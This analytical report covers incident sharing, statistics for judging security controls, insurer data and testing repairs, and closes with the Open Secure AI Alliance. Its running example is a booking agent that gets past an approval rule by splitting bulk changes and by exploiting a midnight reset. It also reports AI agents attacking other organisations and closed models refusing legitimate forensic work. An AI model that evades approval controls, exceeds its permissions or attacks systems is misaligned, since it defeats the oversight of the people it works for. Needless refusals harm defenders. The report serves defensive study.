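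Attackers may find the weakness by automated search even if nobody publishes it, which makes secrecy less useful. Suppose such searches raise the risk without publication to 9% in the example. The closed notice would then leave 13.5 expected attacks instead of six, and publication would need only 88 repairs to do better. Defenders can run automated searches too, but they can check their own systems for this weakness much sooner if someone has told them what to look for.

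### Openness or restriction

The best example in favour of openness is OpenAI's public admission in July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. A private notice could have done the same, but only if OpenAI had known that Anthropic needed one. Publication reaches organisations that nobody thought to warn. It also lets customers and researchers check whether a company has dealt with its failures. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and he expects the same of government agencies.

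The case for restriction is strongest for an attack method that works against many models and that few defenders can block, because attackers could use it the day it was published. Restriction also makes sense for the details of silent monitors. A company may also be willing to give a closed group a frank account of its mistakes that its lawyers would never let it publish.

The choice for a particular finding depends on whether the finder can identify the exposed organisations, how many of them could act on a warning, and how much attackers would learn from it. An exchange could gather some of this information before publishing by sending members a closed notice, asking them a week later whether they had applied the workaround, and comparing the number of members with an estimate of how many organisations have the weakness. If 45 of 50 members had applied the workaround but thousands of other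 companies used the same software, the exchange would have good reason to publish it soon.

Marlow should probably handle its two failures differently. Giving an account too many permissions is a common mistake that attackers already look for, and any company can check its own accounts, so Marlow could publish that part of the payroll record at once. It should give the maker of the booking software time to repair the approval rule before publishing how the agent got past it. In the meantime, it could advise the software's other customers to limit how many shipments an agent can change in a day.

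## Pooling records to learn which controls work

Suppose 200 freight companies run booking agents, and an exchange has collected their reports for a year. Thirty of the companies reported unauthorised bulk changes, and 24 of those had an approval rule like Marlow Freight's. Because most of the failures happened at companies with the rule, someone who read only the reports could easily conclude that it is useless.

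The picture changes once the exchange also counts the companies that had no incident:

| | Incident | No incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the rule** | 24 (a) | 156 (b) | 180 |
| **Lacked the rule** | 6 (c) | 14 (d) | 20 |

Of the companies with the rule, 13% had an incident. Of those without it, 30% did. The *risk ratio* is the first rate divided by the second:

risk ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.133 ÷ 0.30 = 0.44

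A ratio of 1 would mean the two groups had incidents equally often. Companies with the rule had them less than half as often as companies without it. The estimate is rough because only 20 companies lacked the rule, and the true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.2 to just under 1.

Incident reports supply a and c. The exchange has to get b and d from companies that had no incident, which have no obvious reason to contribute. Governments have a similar knowledge gap. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025), which proposes cybersecurity measures for policymakers, names "unmeasured efficacy" as one of two basic problems.

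### When a good control produces more reports

Knowing how many companies have a control isn't enough if the two groups report at different rates. Take two groups of 100 companies:

| | With the control | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 80% | 40% |
| Reports received | 8 | 8 |

The control halves the risk, but the exchange receives eight reports from each group and calculates a risk ratio of 1. The calculated ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the first group's reporting rate and divided by the second's, here 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4. If the reporting rates were 90% and 30%, the exchange would receive nine reports from the first group and six from the second, and the control would appear to increase the risk.

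Such a gap is quite likely when the control is a monitor, because companies without one may never notice their incidents. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Lawyers also object less to a written report when a company's defences were strong. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, for instance if a company with good controls catches an incident early and decides it is too small to report. An exchange can't assume the errors will cancel out.

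### Four ways to improve the count

The simplest remedy is to ask every member for a short report each quarter, even if it had no incidents. Marlow might write that it ran three agents, all with the approval rule on, and that they handled 9,000 booking requests. These figures are *exposure counts*, which measure how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Requests are a better unit than companies because an agent that handles 9,000 requests has more chances to fail than one that handles 90.

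Near misses can show how often a control stops a failure. In Marlow's repeat runs, the approval rule stopped five of the agent's six attempts at a bulk change. A list of incidents would have included only the one that got through. However, an organisation can count refusals only if it records them, and Marlow had switched off the alert for refused requests. Some refusals also stop legitimate work, so an exchange can't treat every one as a near miss.

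Members also have to mean the same thing by "incident" and by "had the control". *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024), a set of lecture slides, compares two surveys of security controls. Adoption of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is 72 out of 100 in one and 24 in the other. Weitzner warns that the surveys used different methods. An exchange that combined them without noticing this would put many companies in the wrong row of the table.

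Finally, an exchange can audit a random sample of companies from both groups. Suppose each group sent in eight reports, and auditors find that companies with the control reported eight of every ten incidents while those without it reported four of every ten. The exchange can then divide the first group's reports by 0.8 and the second's by 0.4 to recover the true figures of 10 and 20. But incidents are rare, so an audit of ten companies in each group would find, on average, one incident in the first and two in the second, too few to estimate a reporting rate. The auditors would have to cover most of the members or examine more plentiful records, such as logs of refused requests.

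Researchers can study some weaknesses without relying on self-reporting. *Risky Business* (2019) measured organisations from the outside and found a strong relationship between peer-to-peer file sharing on their networks and botnet infections, which add computers to a network of hijacked machines. This method would miss many of the controls that matter for agents, such as Marlow's approval rule, which outsiders can't see.

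### Companies that attract more attacks

Perfect reporting would still leave a problem, because companies don't adopt controls at random. In this invented example, companies that are attacked often are more likely to have the control:

| | Incidents with the control | Incidents without it |
|---|---|---|
| Often attacked | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Seldom attacked | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
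| All companies | 17 of 100 (17%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The control halves the risk for both kinds of company, but the bottom row makes it look slightly harmful. This may matter in practice. Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* examined 2,014 large organisations that used the company's security products throughout 2025, and found that attack intensity had the strongest observed link with damage. Trend Micro sells the tools that supplied the measurements, and its customers may not be typical.

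An exchange that knows which companies are attacked often could compare companies with similar attack rates. It can't adjust for differences that nobody has measured, such as how careful the management is. In a stronger test, members who all intend to adopt a control would draw lots to decide who switches it on first, so that for a few months only chance would determine which of them had it.

### How SCRAM adds up secrets

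Companies reluctant to share records of their security failures might still contribute to a combined total. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that adds up encrypted records without revealing any company's own figures. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that earlier exchanges relied on a trusted third party to hold the data, and an intruder could steal it from that party.

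A simpler method lets a group add up numbers that its members keep secret. Suppose Marlow and two other companies lost $40,000, $10,000 and $70,000. Marlow splits its loss into three random amounts that add up to it, such as $15,000, $90,000 and −$65,000, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The others do the same with their losses. Each company then adds the three amounts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to the total loss of $120,000, but no company has seen the amounts it would need to work out another's loss.

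SCRAM uses encryption instead. Each company fills in a spreadsheet with the same layout, and the platform adds each cell across all the companies while the numbers remain encrypted. Every company then has to apply its own secret key before anyone can read the totals.

The first run, in 2020, involved seven large companies and 50 incidents, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* reports six companies. The companies recorded which of nearly 200 standard security measures they had taken, which had failed, and what each incident cost. Failure to block malware, communication over unauthorised ports (network openings that should be closed), and poor log management each accounted for more than $1 million.

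Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports, so the losses show that this control can fail in practice. That is useful to any organisation that has the control and assumes it works. We can't tell from these losses how much worse a company would do without the control, because no company in the group lacked it, which left the bottom row of the risk-ratio table empty.

### Four incidents at 25 firms

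A later run shows more clearly what SCRAM can measure. For *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues (2024) collected data from 25 large US firms that belong to the same sharing organisation, which they don't name. The data cover January 2021 to June 2023.

| What each firm entered | Combined result |
|---|---|
| How fully it had implemented each of 22 controls | An average of 78%, with a count of firms at each of four levels |
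| Number of incidents that cost more than $5,000 | Four, at three firms |
| Total losses | $580,000 |
| Up to five failed controls for each incident | Five different controls |

Four incidents among 25 firms in two and a half years is a rate of 0.064 per firm per year. With so few incidents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.16.

The firms judged for themselves which controls had failed, and SCRAM divided each loss equally among the controls they named. "Evaluate employee skills" had the largest attributed loss, at $325,000, compared with $15,000 for multi-factor authentication. One expensive incident could have produced most of that difference.

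Losses blamed on a control are also a poor guide to its value. In Weitzner's municipal data, patching has a maturity score of 64 and a loss score of 80, the top of the scale. Incident response has a maturity score of only 21 but a loss score of 20, the bottom of the scale. Missing patches are an obvious thing to blame because they let attackers in, while a town may not think to blame a poor response for making the damage worse. The scores are therefore not a reason for towns to patch less and plan their responses more.

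Reynolds and colleagues also offer firms a formula for forecasting their own risk. The average firm in the group can expect to lose $9,280 a year. To adjust this figure for its own security, a firm multiplies it by e^(−4.796x), where x is how far its weighted controls are above or below the group's average. The forecast is $49,723 for a firm 35% below average and $1,732 for one 35% above.

To draw the curve, the researchers assumed that better controls reduce losses, so these figures are not evidence for that relationship. They could not tell from SCRAM's totals how secure the firms with incidents were, so they assigned the largest loss to a firm 30% below average and the smallest to one 15% above average, then fitted a curve through those points and the average. They say they would prefer to use the real correlation between losses and controls, and that tools for calculating it are still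 in development.

SCRAM adds up each column separately, so its totals cannot show whether firms with a control had fewer incidents. Suppose 20 of the 25 firms had fully implemented multi-factor authentication. If the three firms with incidents were all among those 20, then 15% of firms with the control and none without it would have had an incident. If all three were among the other five, the figures would be 0% with the control and 60% without it. The totals would be the same in both cases.

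SCRAM can already count yes-or-no answers, so each firm could mark one of the four cells in the risk-ratio table for each control. But in a small group, the extra detail makes it easier to identify a firm's answers. Reynolds and colleagues could estimate, by subtraction from even the existing totals, that the largest loss was about $450,000. Another member that knew which firm had suffered a bad incident could have made the same estimate.

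The small number of participants is an even bigger limitation. Suppose 6.4% of companies without a control have an incident in a given year, and the control halves that rate. A study would need about 700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. SCRAM has been used with seven companies, then with 25. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, by Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, reports its use with 83 local governments. Weitzner puts the municipal incident rate at 1.6% a year, and at that rate a study would need about 2,900 local governments in each group.

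Weitzner nevertheless proposes a liability safe harbour for firms that set their security budgets by a validated method of this kind. Validation matters because a court relying on the present curve would also be relying on the assumption behind it.

### What insurers can count

Insurers have enough customers for such comparisons and can fill in all four cells of the table. Applicants describe their controls before they buy a policy, and the insurer later learns which of them make a claim and keeps records of those that never do.

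*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from outside computing, a US project that collects malpractice claims against anaesthetists and turns the lessons into recommended practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

Those death rates include patients who came to no harm in the denominator, so they are good evidence that anaesthesia became safer, but weaker evidence that any one practice helped, since much else in medicine changed over the same two decades. Trout and colleagues also report that deaths and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Those percentages don't account for how many patients were treated. If severe claims had stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 119, the severe share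 would have fallen to 32% without anyone being safer.

Their car insurance example has a similar strength and weakness. People in rollover crashes were 27% less likely to be seriously injured or killed in vehicles from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Trout and colleagues credit much of the improvement to design changes that insurers' crash ratings prompted. The comparison counts rollovers as well as injuries, but manufacturers strengthened roofs and added airbags in the same period, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

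Cyber insurers have come to agree on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication. Requiring these controls may prevent attacks, but it also makes them harder to study. If insurers refuse customers who lack a control, their records will soon contain hardly any companies without it to use for comparison, just as SCRAM's first run contained no company that left its ports open.

Claims also omit a lot. Among businesses with cyber insurance, policies cover only 28% of losses in the average breach, according to Trout and colleagues, and a company has little reason to claim for a loss smaller than its deductible. Insurers usually learn about controls from an annual questionnaire that they take largely on trust, and an applicant that overstates its defences may pay a lower premium. Reynolds and colleagues say that insurers have the best data on how often incidents happen but know too little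 about their customers' security.

Insurers also have a financial reason to learn which controls work. They lose money if they discount premiums for a useless control, so a discount is a sign that the insurer expects the control to work. But an insurer that knows which controls work can price its policies better than its rivals, and may prefer to keep that knowledge to itself.

### The proposal for AI incidents

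Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and near misses from public reports and their customers' private records. It would record the type of system, the harm, the estimated loss, the cause if known, and technical evidence such as logs of the agent's tool use. Many of the people behind the proposal would benefit from it. The lead author works for AIUC, the AI insurance company whose co-founders wrote the SC Media commentary, and others work for insurers and brokers. The paper also has contributors from universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

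The database would cover only incidents, and its proposed fields describe what went wrong but not which controls the company had. Under other parts of the plan, insurers would use standard forms to ask applicants about their agents' safeguards, and would work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI. If insurers linked those records to the incidents, they could calculate a risk ratio for each control.

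Most insurers could not make that link now. Trout and colleagues say that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude them. An insurer that hasn't asked which customers run agents can't count those whose agents caused no trouble.

Trout and colleagues made a first attempt at counting exposure with public data. To get an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, they combined four measures of AI incidents into one index and five measures of AI use into another, both starting in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

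The fall is probably smaller than that. News reports and lawsuits cover only some incidents, and Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine. In the only comparison where both figures come from one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and abuse reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the rate per message fell by only about 12%. This estimate is also biased, because a company that looks harder for misuse finds more of it. The researchers also had to exclude a mass deletion of shared links, which followed a policy change and made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024.

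Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the result directional. A better version of the analysis still couldn't show whether an approval rule or a monitor works, because it would combine all AI systems regardless of their safeguards.

They are more optimistic about secrecy, arguing that much AI incident data, such as how often a model invents facts, is less sensitive than data about cyberattacks because it can't help an attacker. That is true of hallucination rates, but records of control failures will often contain details that could help an attacker, such as Marlow's discovery that its agent could get past the approval rule by splitting a request. Insurers could pool counts of failures freely, but would need to separate out the descriptions and protect them.

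Competition is likely to be a harder obstacle. US law already lets insurers pool claims data, yet major cyber insurers did not form their data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less to lose by sharing because their data goes out of date within months. This is plausible, but data that ages so quickly is also less useful to everyone. They say the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase in a year. A study that spent a year collecting incidents would average over agents with very different abilities, and its risk ratio might not hold for the next generation.

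In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what would most improve AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions about what would help, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers.

The data is much further behind. Trout and colleagues report that developers and the companies that use their models hold detailed records separately, while public databases are broad but shallow. Some large brokers have begun to share information, but the industry-wide pool is still a proposal, and SCRAM's published results concern conventional security controls. Insurers could start at the next renewals by asking every customer whether it runs agents, how many requests those agents handle, and whether a person must approve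 large changes.

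## Verifying a fix so that others can trust it

After its booking near miss, Marlow Freight changed its approval rule to stop its agent from avoiding approval by splitting a bulk change into small requests. The booking system now counts the shipments the agent changes in a day and asks for a person's approval after the twentieth. Before other freight companies copy the new rule, they need to know whether it works and how Marlow found out.

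A thorough test has six steps:

1. Make the failure happen on the unrepaired system.
2. Apply the repair and change nothing else.
3. Repeat the same test.
4. Try variants of the failure.
5. Check that ordinary work still gets done.
6. Give an outsider everything they need to repeat the test.

### Repeating the original failure

Reproducing the failure before testing the fix shows that the test can detect it. Marlow had already done this in its 20 repeat runs. If it had tested only the repaired system and seen no failure, the reason might have been a mistake in its saved copy of the carrier's help page rather than the fix.

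In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) guarded against this kind of error when they tested repairs to packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. For each flaw, they needed a demonstration attack and a check of whether it had succeeded. They ran the check before the attack and rejected the demonstration if the check already indicated success. They also rejected attacks that caused the damage directly instead of through the flaw. An AI model wrote some of the attacks, and such models sometimes produce fake demonstrations of this kind.

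They had to leave out 37 flaws because the vulnerable version was no longer available to install. Marlow could have the same problem if its supplier retires the model, so it should do the "before" runs early and keep the results. It should also run the old and repaired systems side by side if it can. Otherwise, a change to the model between the two sets of runs could look like a successful repair.

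Marlow then did 20 more runs with the daily total in place, and no bulk change got through. Some software patches fail this basic test. Among 947 patched Node.js flaws, the patch blocked the demonstration attack in 812 cases (86%). In 94 cases the attack still worked, and in 41 the patched version was unavailable or wouldn't install. Some of those 94 failures may be clerical errors, since a security notice can name the wrong version. To allow for that, Afonso and colleagues tried the latest version of each package. The attack still worked on two packages, one with more than 980,000 downloads a week and the other with more than 500,000, although every notice listed those versions as safe.

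### How often repairs fall short

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes for about 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. They found 440 flaws that developers had returned to more than a day after the first fix, and read the code changes for a random 50. In 26 of these the original fix was incomplete, and in 17 it had introduced a new error (four had both problems). They estimated that about 7% of all security fixes are incomplete and 5% do some harm. With a sample of 50, the 7% could be from about 5.5% to 9%. The true figure is probably higher, because they could find a later correction only if it mentioned the original fix or flaw. Developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete fix.

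*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) reports much lower rates of faulty fixes. Of 25,113 flaws with open-source patches in the US National Vulnerability Database, 641 (2.6%) had an incomplete fix and 119 (0.5%) had a fix that introduced a bug. But the study counted only the patches listed in the database, whereas Li and Paxson also searched the projects' own histories. That search nearly doubled the share of flaws with more than one fix, from 11.5% to 22%.

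The two studies also differ on how quickly developers completed incomplete fixes. In the newer study, developers completed nearly two-thirds of them within a day, a group that Li and Paxson had set aside as harmless. The database probably misses many of the fixes that took longer to complete, because its staff seldom return to an entry after publishing it.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether seven machine-learning models could determine from the code alone if a fix was incomplete. Each was right less than half the time. The researchers excluded large language models because their training data might have included the answers, so newer systems may do better.

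### Trying variants

Marlow's daily total passed the original test but reset at midnight. When an employee gave the agent the same task on the test system at 11:50 p.m., the agent changed 20 shipments before the reset and 20 after it without needing approval.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unreported software flaws, has found similar gaps in many commercial patches. Its review, *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if developers have applied it everywhere it is needed. Stone found that vendors often block only the route used in the demonstration attack. In one Windows case, attackers got back into the printing software by sending it a different type of message.

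Stone's reviews cover zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In 2020, 6 of the 24 detected zero-days were closely related to flaws already made public. In the first half of 2022, at least 9 of 18 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched (Stone, 2022). For the whole of 2022, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* puts the figure at 17 of 41. These figures suggest that attackers study old flaws to find new ones. They are shares of detected attacks, so they don't mean that a quarter or half of all patches fail.

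Knowing the cause of a failure helps testers choose which variants to try, since nobody can test them all. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 faulty repairs to the Linux kernel. Developers had mistaken a symptom for the cause, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new mistake while writing the repair. One repair corrected several file systems but missed another with the same fault. The sample is small and contains only repairs already described as incomplete or incorrect. Still, when the researchers searched 1,615 Linux flaws for overlooked code, they found two more incomplete repairs.

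Marlow's daily total addressed only request splitting, which was one way for the agent to change shipments that nobody had asked about. The agent should never have been able to change those shipments at all. Marlow therefore replaced the daily total with a permission that lets the agent change only the shipment an employee has selected. This closed the midnight gap, and probably others that Marlow hadn't thought of. Marlow then had to restart testing, because its earlier clean runs were for a different fix. It also needed to check every other tool through which the agent could change a booking.

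The same kind of flaw often reappears after a repair. Afonso and colleagues found that 45% of the Node.js flaws published in 2026 were of a kind that developers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year up to 2024. Without OpenClaw, an AI agent that accounts for about 40% of these repeats, the 2026 figure is 34%. The new flaws may be in different code, and people may be searching popular packages more closely, so the repeats don't prove that the earlier repairs failed. Once attackers adapt to a defence, any fixed set of tests will overstate how well it works, which is one reason OpenAI keeps searching for new attacks on its own agents.

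### Checking that ordinary work still gets done

A fix can also introduce new bugs. Qi and colleagues describe a Linux fix meant to reject network devices with illegal names. The developer misread the result of the name check, so the fixed system rejected most legal names too. Qi and colleagues advise vendors to test that a fix stops the original attack, adds no new bugs and leaves normal operation intact.

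Marlow's daily total would have done badly on this test. The agent handles dozens of unrelated requests on a busy day, and every request after the twentieth would have needed approval. Employees who have to approve a hundred harmless changes soon stop reading them or switch off the approval step, as the developers did in one of Salomon and colleagues' examples.

The narrower permission causes less trouble. When Marlow replayed 200 ordinary requests, the agent completed 197, compared with 198 before the repair. But if a flood closes a depot, an employee now has to select every affected shipment by hand. Marlow should mention this in its record, because another company might have floods more often.

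A later change can undo a working fix. Stone's 2022 review covers a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reopened in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Marlow should keep its tests and run them again whenever someone changes the agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions.

### How many clean runs are enough

Before the repair, Marlow's agent bypassed the approval rule in one of 20 runs, or 5%. If that was the true rate and the repair did nothing, another 20 runs would still have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of showing no bypass. Twenty runs without a bypass are therefore weak evidence that the repair works.

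Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. If no failure occurs, the result excludes a failure rate of p at 95% confidence when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For a failure rate of 5%, 58 runs are just too few (0.95^58 = 0.051) and 59 are enough (0.95^59 = 0.0485).

| Runs, all clean | Failure rate excluded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% or more |
| 12 | 22% or more |
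| 20 | 14% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

After OpenAI rebuilt its shared service on 6 July 2026, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Even if the attempts were independent, three failures rule out only success rates of 63% or more.

The 95% describes the test, not the chance that the repair works. An agent that fails 5% of the time would pass all 59 runs less than one time in 20. A failure rate just under 5% may also be too high. If misleading pages turned up in 1,000 requests a year, the agent could still fail nearly 50 times.

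Runs count separately only if they are independent. Marlow has to clear the agent's memory between runs, and if its settings make the agent respond identically each time, 59 runs are no better than one. Marlow should also decide on the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If the true failure rate were 5%, a company that repeated the 59-run test 20 times would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one set with no failures, and could publish only that set. A company that wants to accept a repair despite one failure has to plan for 93 runs from the start.

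Marlow should also record how often the agent tried to change other shipments. Suppose it tried in 18 of the 59 runs and the booking system refused every time. The new permission has then been tested only 18 times, which rules out a leak rate of about 15% or more per attempt. If the agent never tried, the runs don't test the permission at all. Marlow can largely fill this gap by sending forbidden requests directly to the booking system. The system follows fixed rules, so if it refuses a request once, it should refuse that request every time.

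Small companies could share the work of testing a repair. If five companies each do 12 runs without a failure, each company alone can exclude only failure rates of 22% or more. Their combined 60 runs can exclude rates of 5% or more, but only if they all test the same repair with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and outside content.

Suppose four of the companies have agents that never fail, while the fifth uses a different tool and its agent fails 20% of the time. All 60 runs would still have about a 7% chance (0.8^12) of being clean, and the fifth company would then wrongly believe that its failure rate was below 5%. When set-ups differ, the pooled result limits only the average failure rate across the five companies. Each company can rely only on its own 12 runs to estimate its own rate. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could publish reusable tests, which would give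 companies the same task but not the same set-up.

### Formats for the result

A recipient needs to know exactly which version passed the test, and public records are sometimes wrong about this. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which a user pointed out that the national database listed the wrong patch for a flaw. The developer did not want to correct it and replied, "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping."

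VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a format for stating whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The vendor marks the product as "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". If the answer is "not affected", the vendor must also explain why, for example because the product never runs the flawed code. This saves customers from investigating every warning about a component in the product. If the weakness in the approval rule had a CVE identifier, the maker of the booking software could use VEX to announce which version fixes it. But VEX has no standard field for how many times the fix was tested.

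The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is closer to what Marlow needs. Its assessment results format records which controls an assessor examined, when and how, what the assessor observed, and whether each control met its objective. Marlow could enter the narrower permission as the control and the 59 runs as an observation. But it would have to add the number of attempts and failures as text or custom fields, which another company's software might not be able to interpret.

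A signed attestation is a statement with a digital signature, often about a particular file. In the open-source framework in-toto, the statement includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file and a claim about it, for example that it passed certain tests. If anyone changes the file, its fingerprint changes, and a recipient can see that the test result belongs to a different version.

The signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed this exact statement and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the tests took place, that they were any good, or that the signer's system today is the one that passed. Marlow, or anyone who stole its key, could sign a false claim of 59 clean runs. Hosted AI models pose another problem because customers have no file to fingerprint. A second company's signature adds little unless that company has repeated the test.

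### When an outsider repeats the test

To check the repair, an outsider needs the test, the saved outside content, the details of the set-up and, ideally, the unrepaired version. The outsider should also write new variants of the test, because Marlow may have adjusted its repair to pass the tests it already knew. Stone encourages vendors to show a planned patch to the person who reported the flaw, who can then check whether it deals with the cause.

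The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked auditing protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for high-quality attack testing second in cost-effectiveness. Both could bring business to the researchers from Irregular.

Competitors can test each other's systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. They looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and resisting oversight. The tests measured how the models behaved at the time and did not check whether a particular fix had worked.

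Government institutes have come closer to retesting repairs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested successive versions of the filters that protect the company's models. One attack led Anthropic to redesign the filters instead of blocking only that attack. The institutes also built an automated system that later produced another effective attack, which Anthropic was using to make further improvements.

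OpenAI had a similar arrangement with AISI from May 2025. AISI attacked prototype safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testing produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Successful attacks then required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. AISI also had advantages that real attackers lack, such as access to the monitor's written reasoning and an account that OpenAI would not ban. This is good evidence of improvement, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives failure counts from before and after the repairs, so another company can't tell how large the improvement was.

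In July 2025 CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. A VEX statement written at that point might have listed the product as "not affected". CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time.

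OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, but it doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. A retest could have been short because the attack had worked 50% of the time. Five failed attempts in a row would have ruled out that success rate with 95% confidence, though ruling out a rate of 5% would have taken 59.

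## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its draft findings exchange

The draft exchange SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026. Six days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited that attack as the reason for the alliance. In *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*, Mboizi (2026) quotes him as saying that closed AI "blocked essential forensics" and that an open model helped to contain the intrusion.

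Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* lists 37 founding members, including Cisco, IBM, SAP and Hugging Face. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. They include Mistral and SpaceXAI, which develop their own models, and JFrog, whose software OpenAI's agents had exploited. Bluewin's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Form AI Security Alliance* reports that joining creates no legally binding obligations.

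Besides drafting SAFE, members share open-source security tools, two of which could help produce or reuse security evidence. Uber's ADR reconstructs what an agent did, from its instructions to the outcome, and Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Microsoft's RAMPART turns real incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes, which would help Marlow Freight notice if a later change undid its repair. Nvidia published these descriptions, which come from the members themselves. In SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC asks how anyone would validate contributions to open-source projects, which volunteers largely run. He thinks signed code may help, although a signature alone doesn't show that a tool works.

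Nvidia ran the alliance for about five weeks. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Nvidia handed it over on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) followed with a press release on 14 September. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) says the foundation had been a partner since the launch. The alliance was already building on one of the foundation's projects, Akrites. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites in June, describing a shared response team and a single process for coordinated disclosure of flaws in open-source software. SAFE would also take failures like Marlow's, for which nobody can issue a patch.

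### The argument for open models

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run on their own computers. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that during the July attack, Hugging Face first tried closed commercial models for its forensic work, but their safeguards blocked the analysis. Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines, and describes the closed tools as "unable to distinguish attackers from defenders".

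Nvidia concludes that defenders need capable models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. A company with its own copy of a model isn't subject to another company's refusals and doesn't have to send that company the records of an attack. Nvidia therefore wants governments to treat open models as defensive assets and to avoid blanket restrictions on them.

The episode is good evidence that refusals can get in a defender's way, although one case can't show how often they do. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because the developer of a closed model could give vetted security teams a version that refuses less. However, a team that had not arranged this before an attack might get access too late, and would still have to send its records to the developer.

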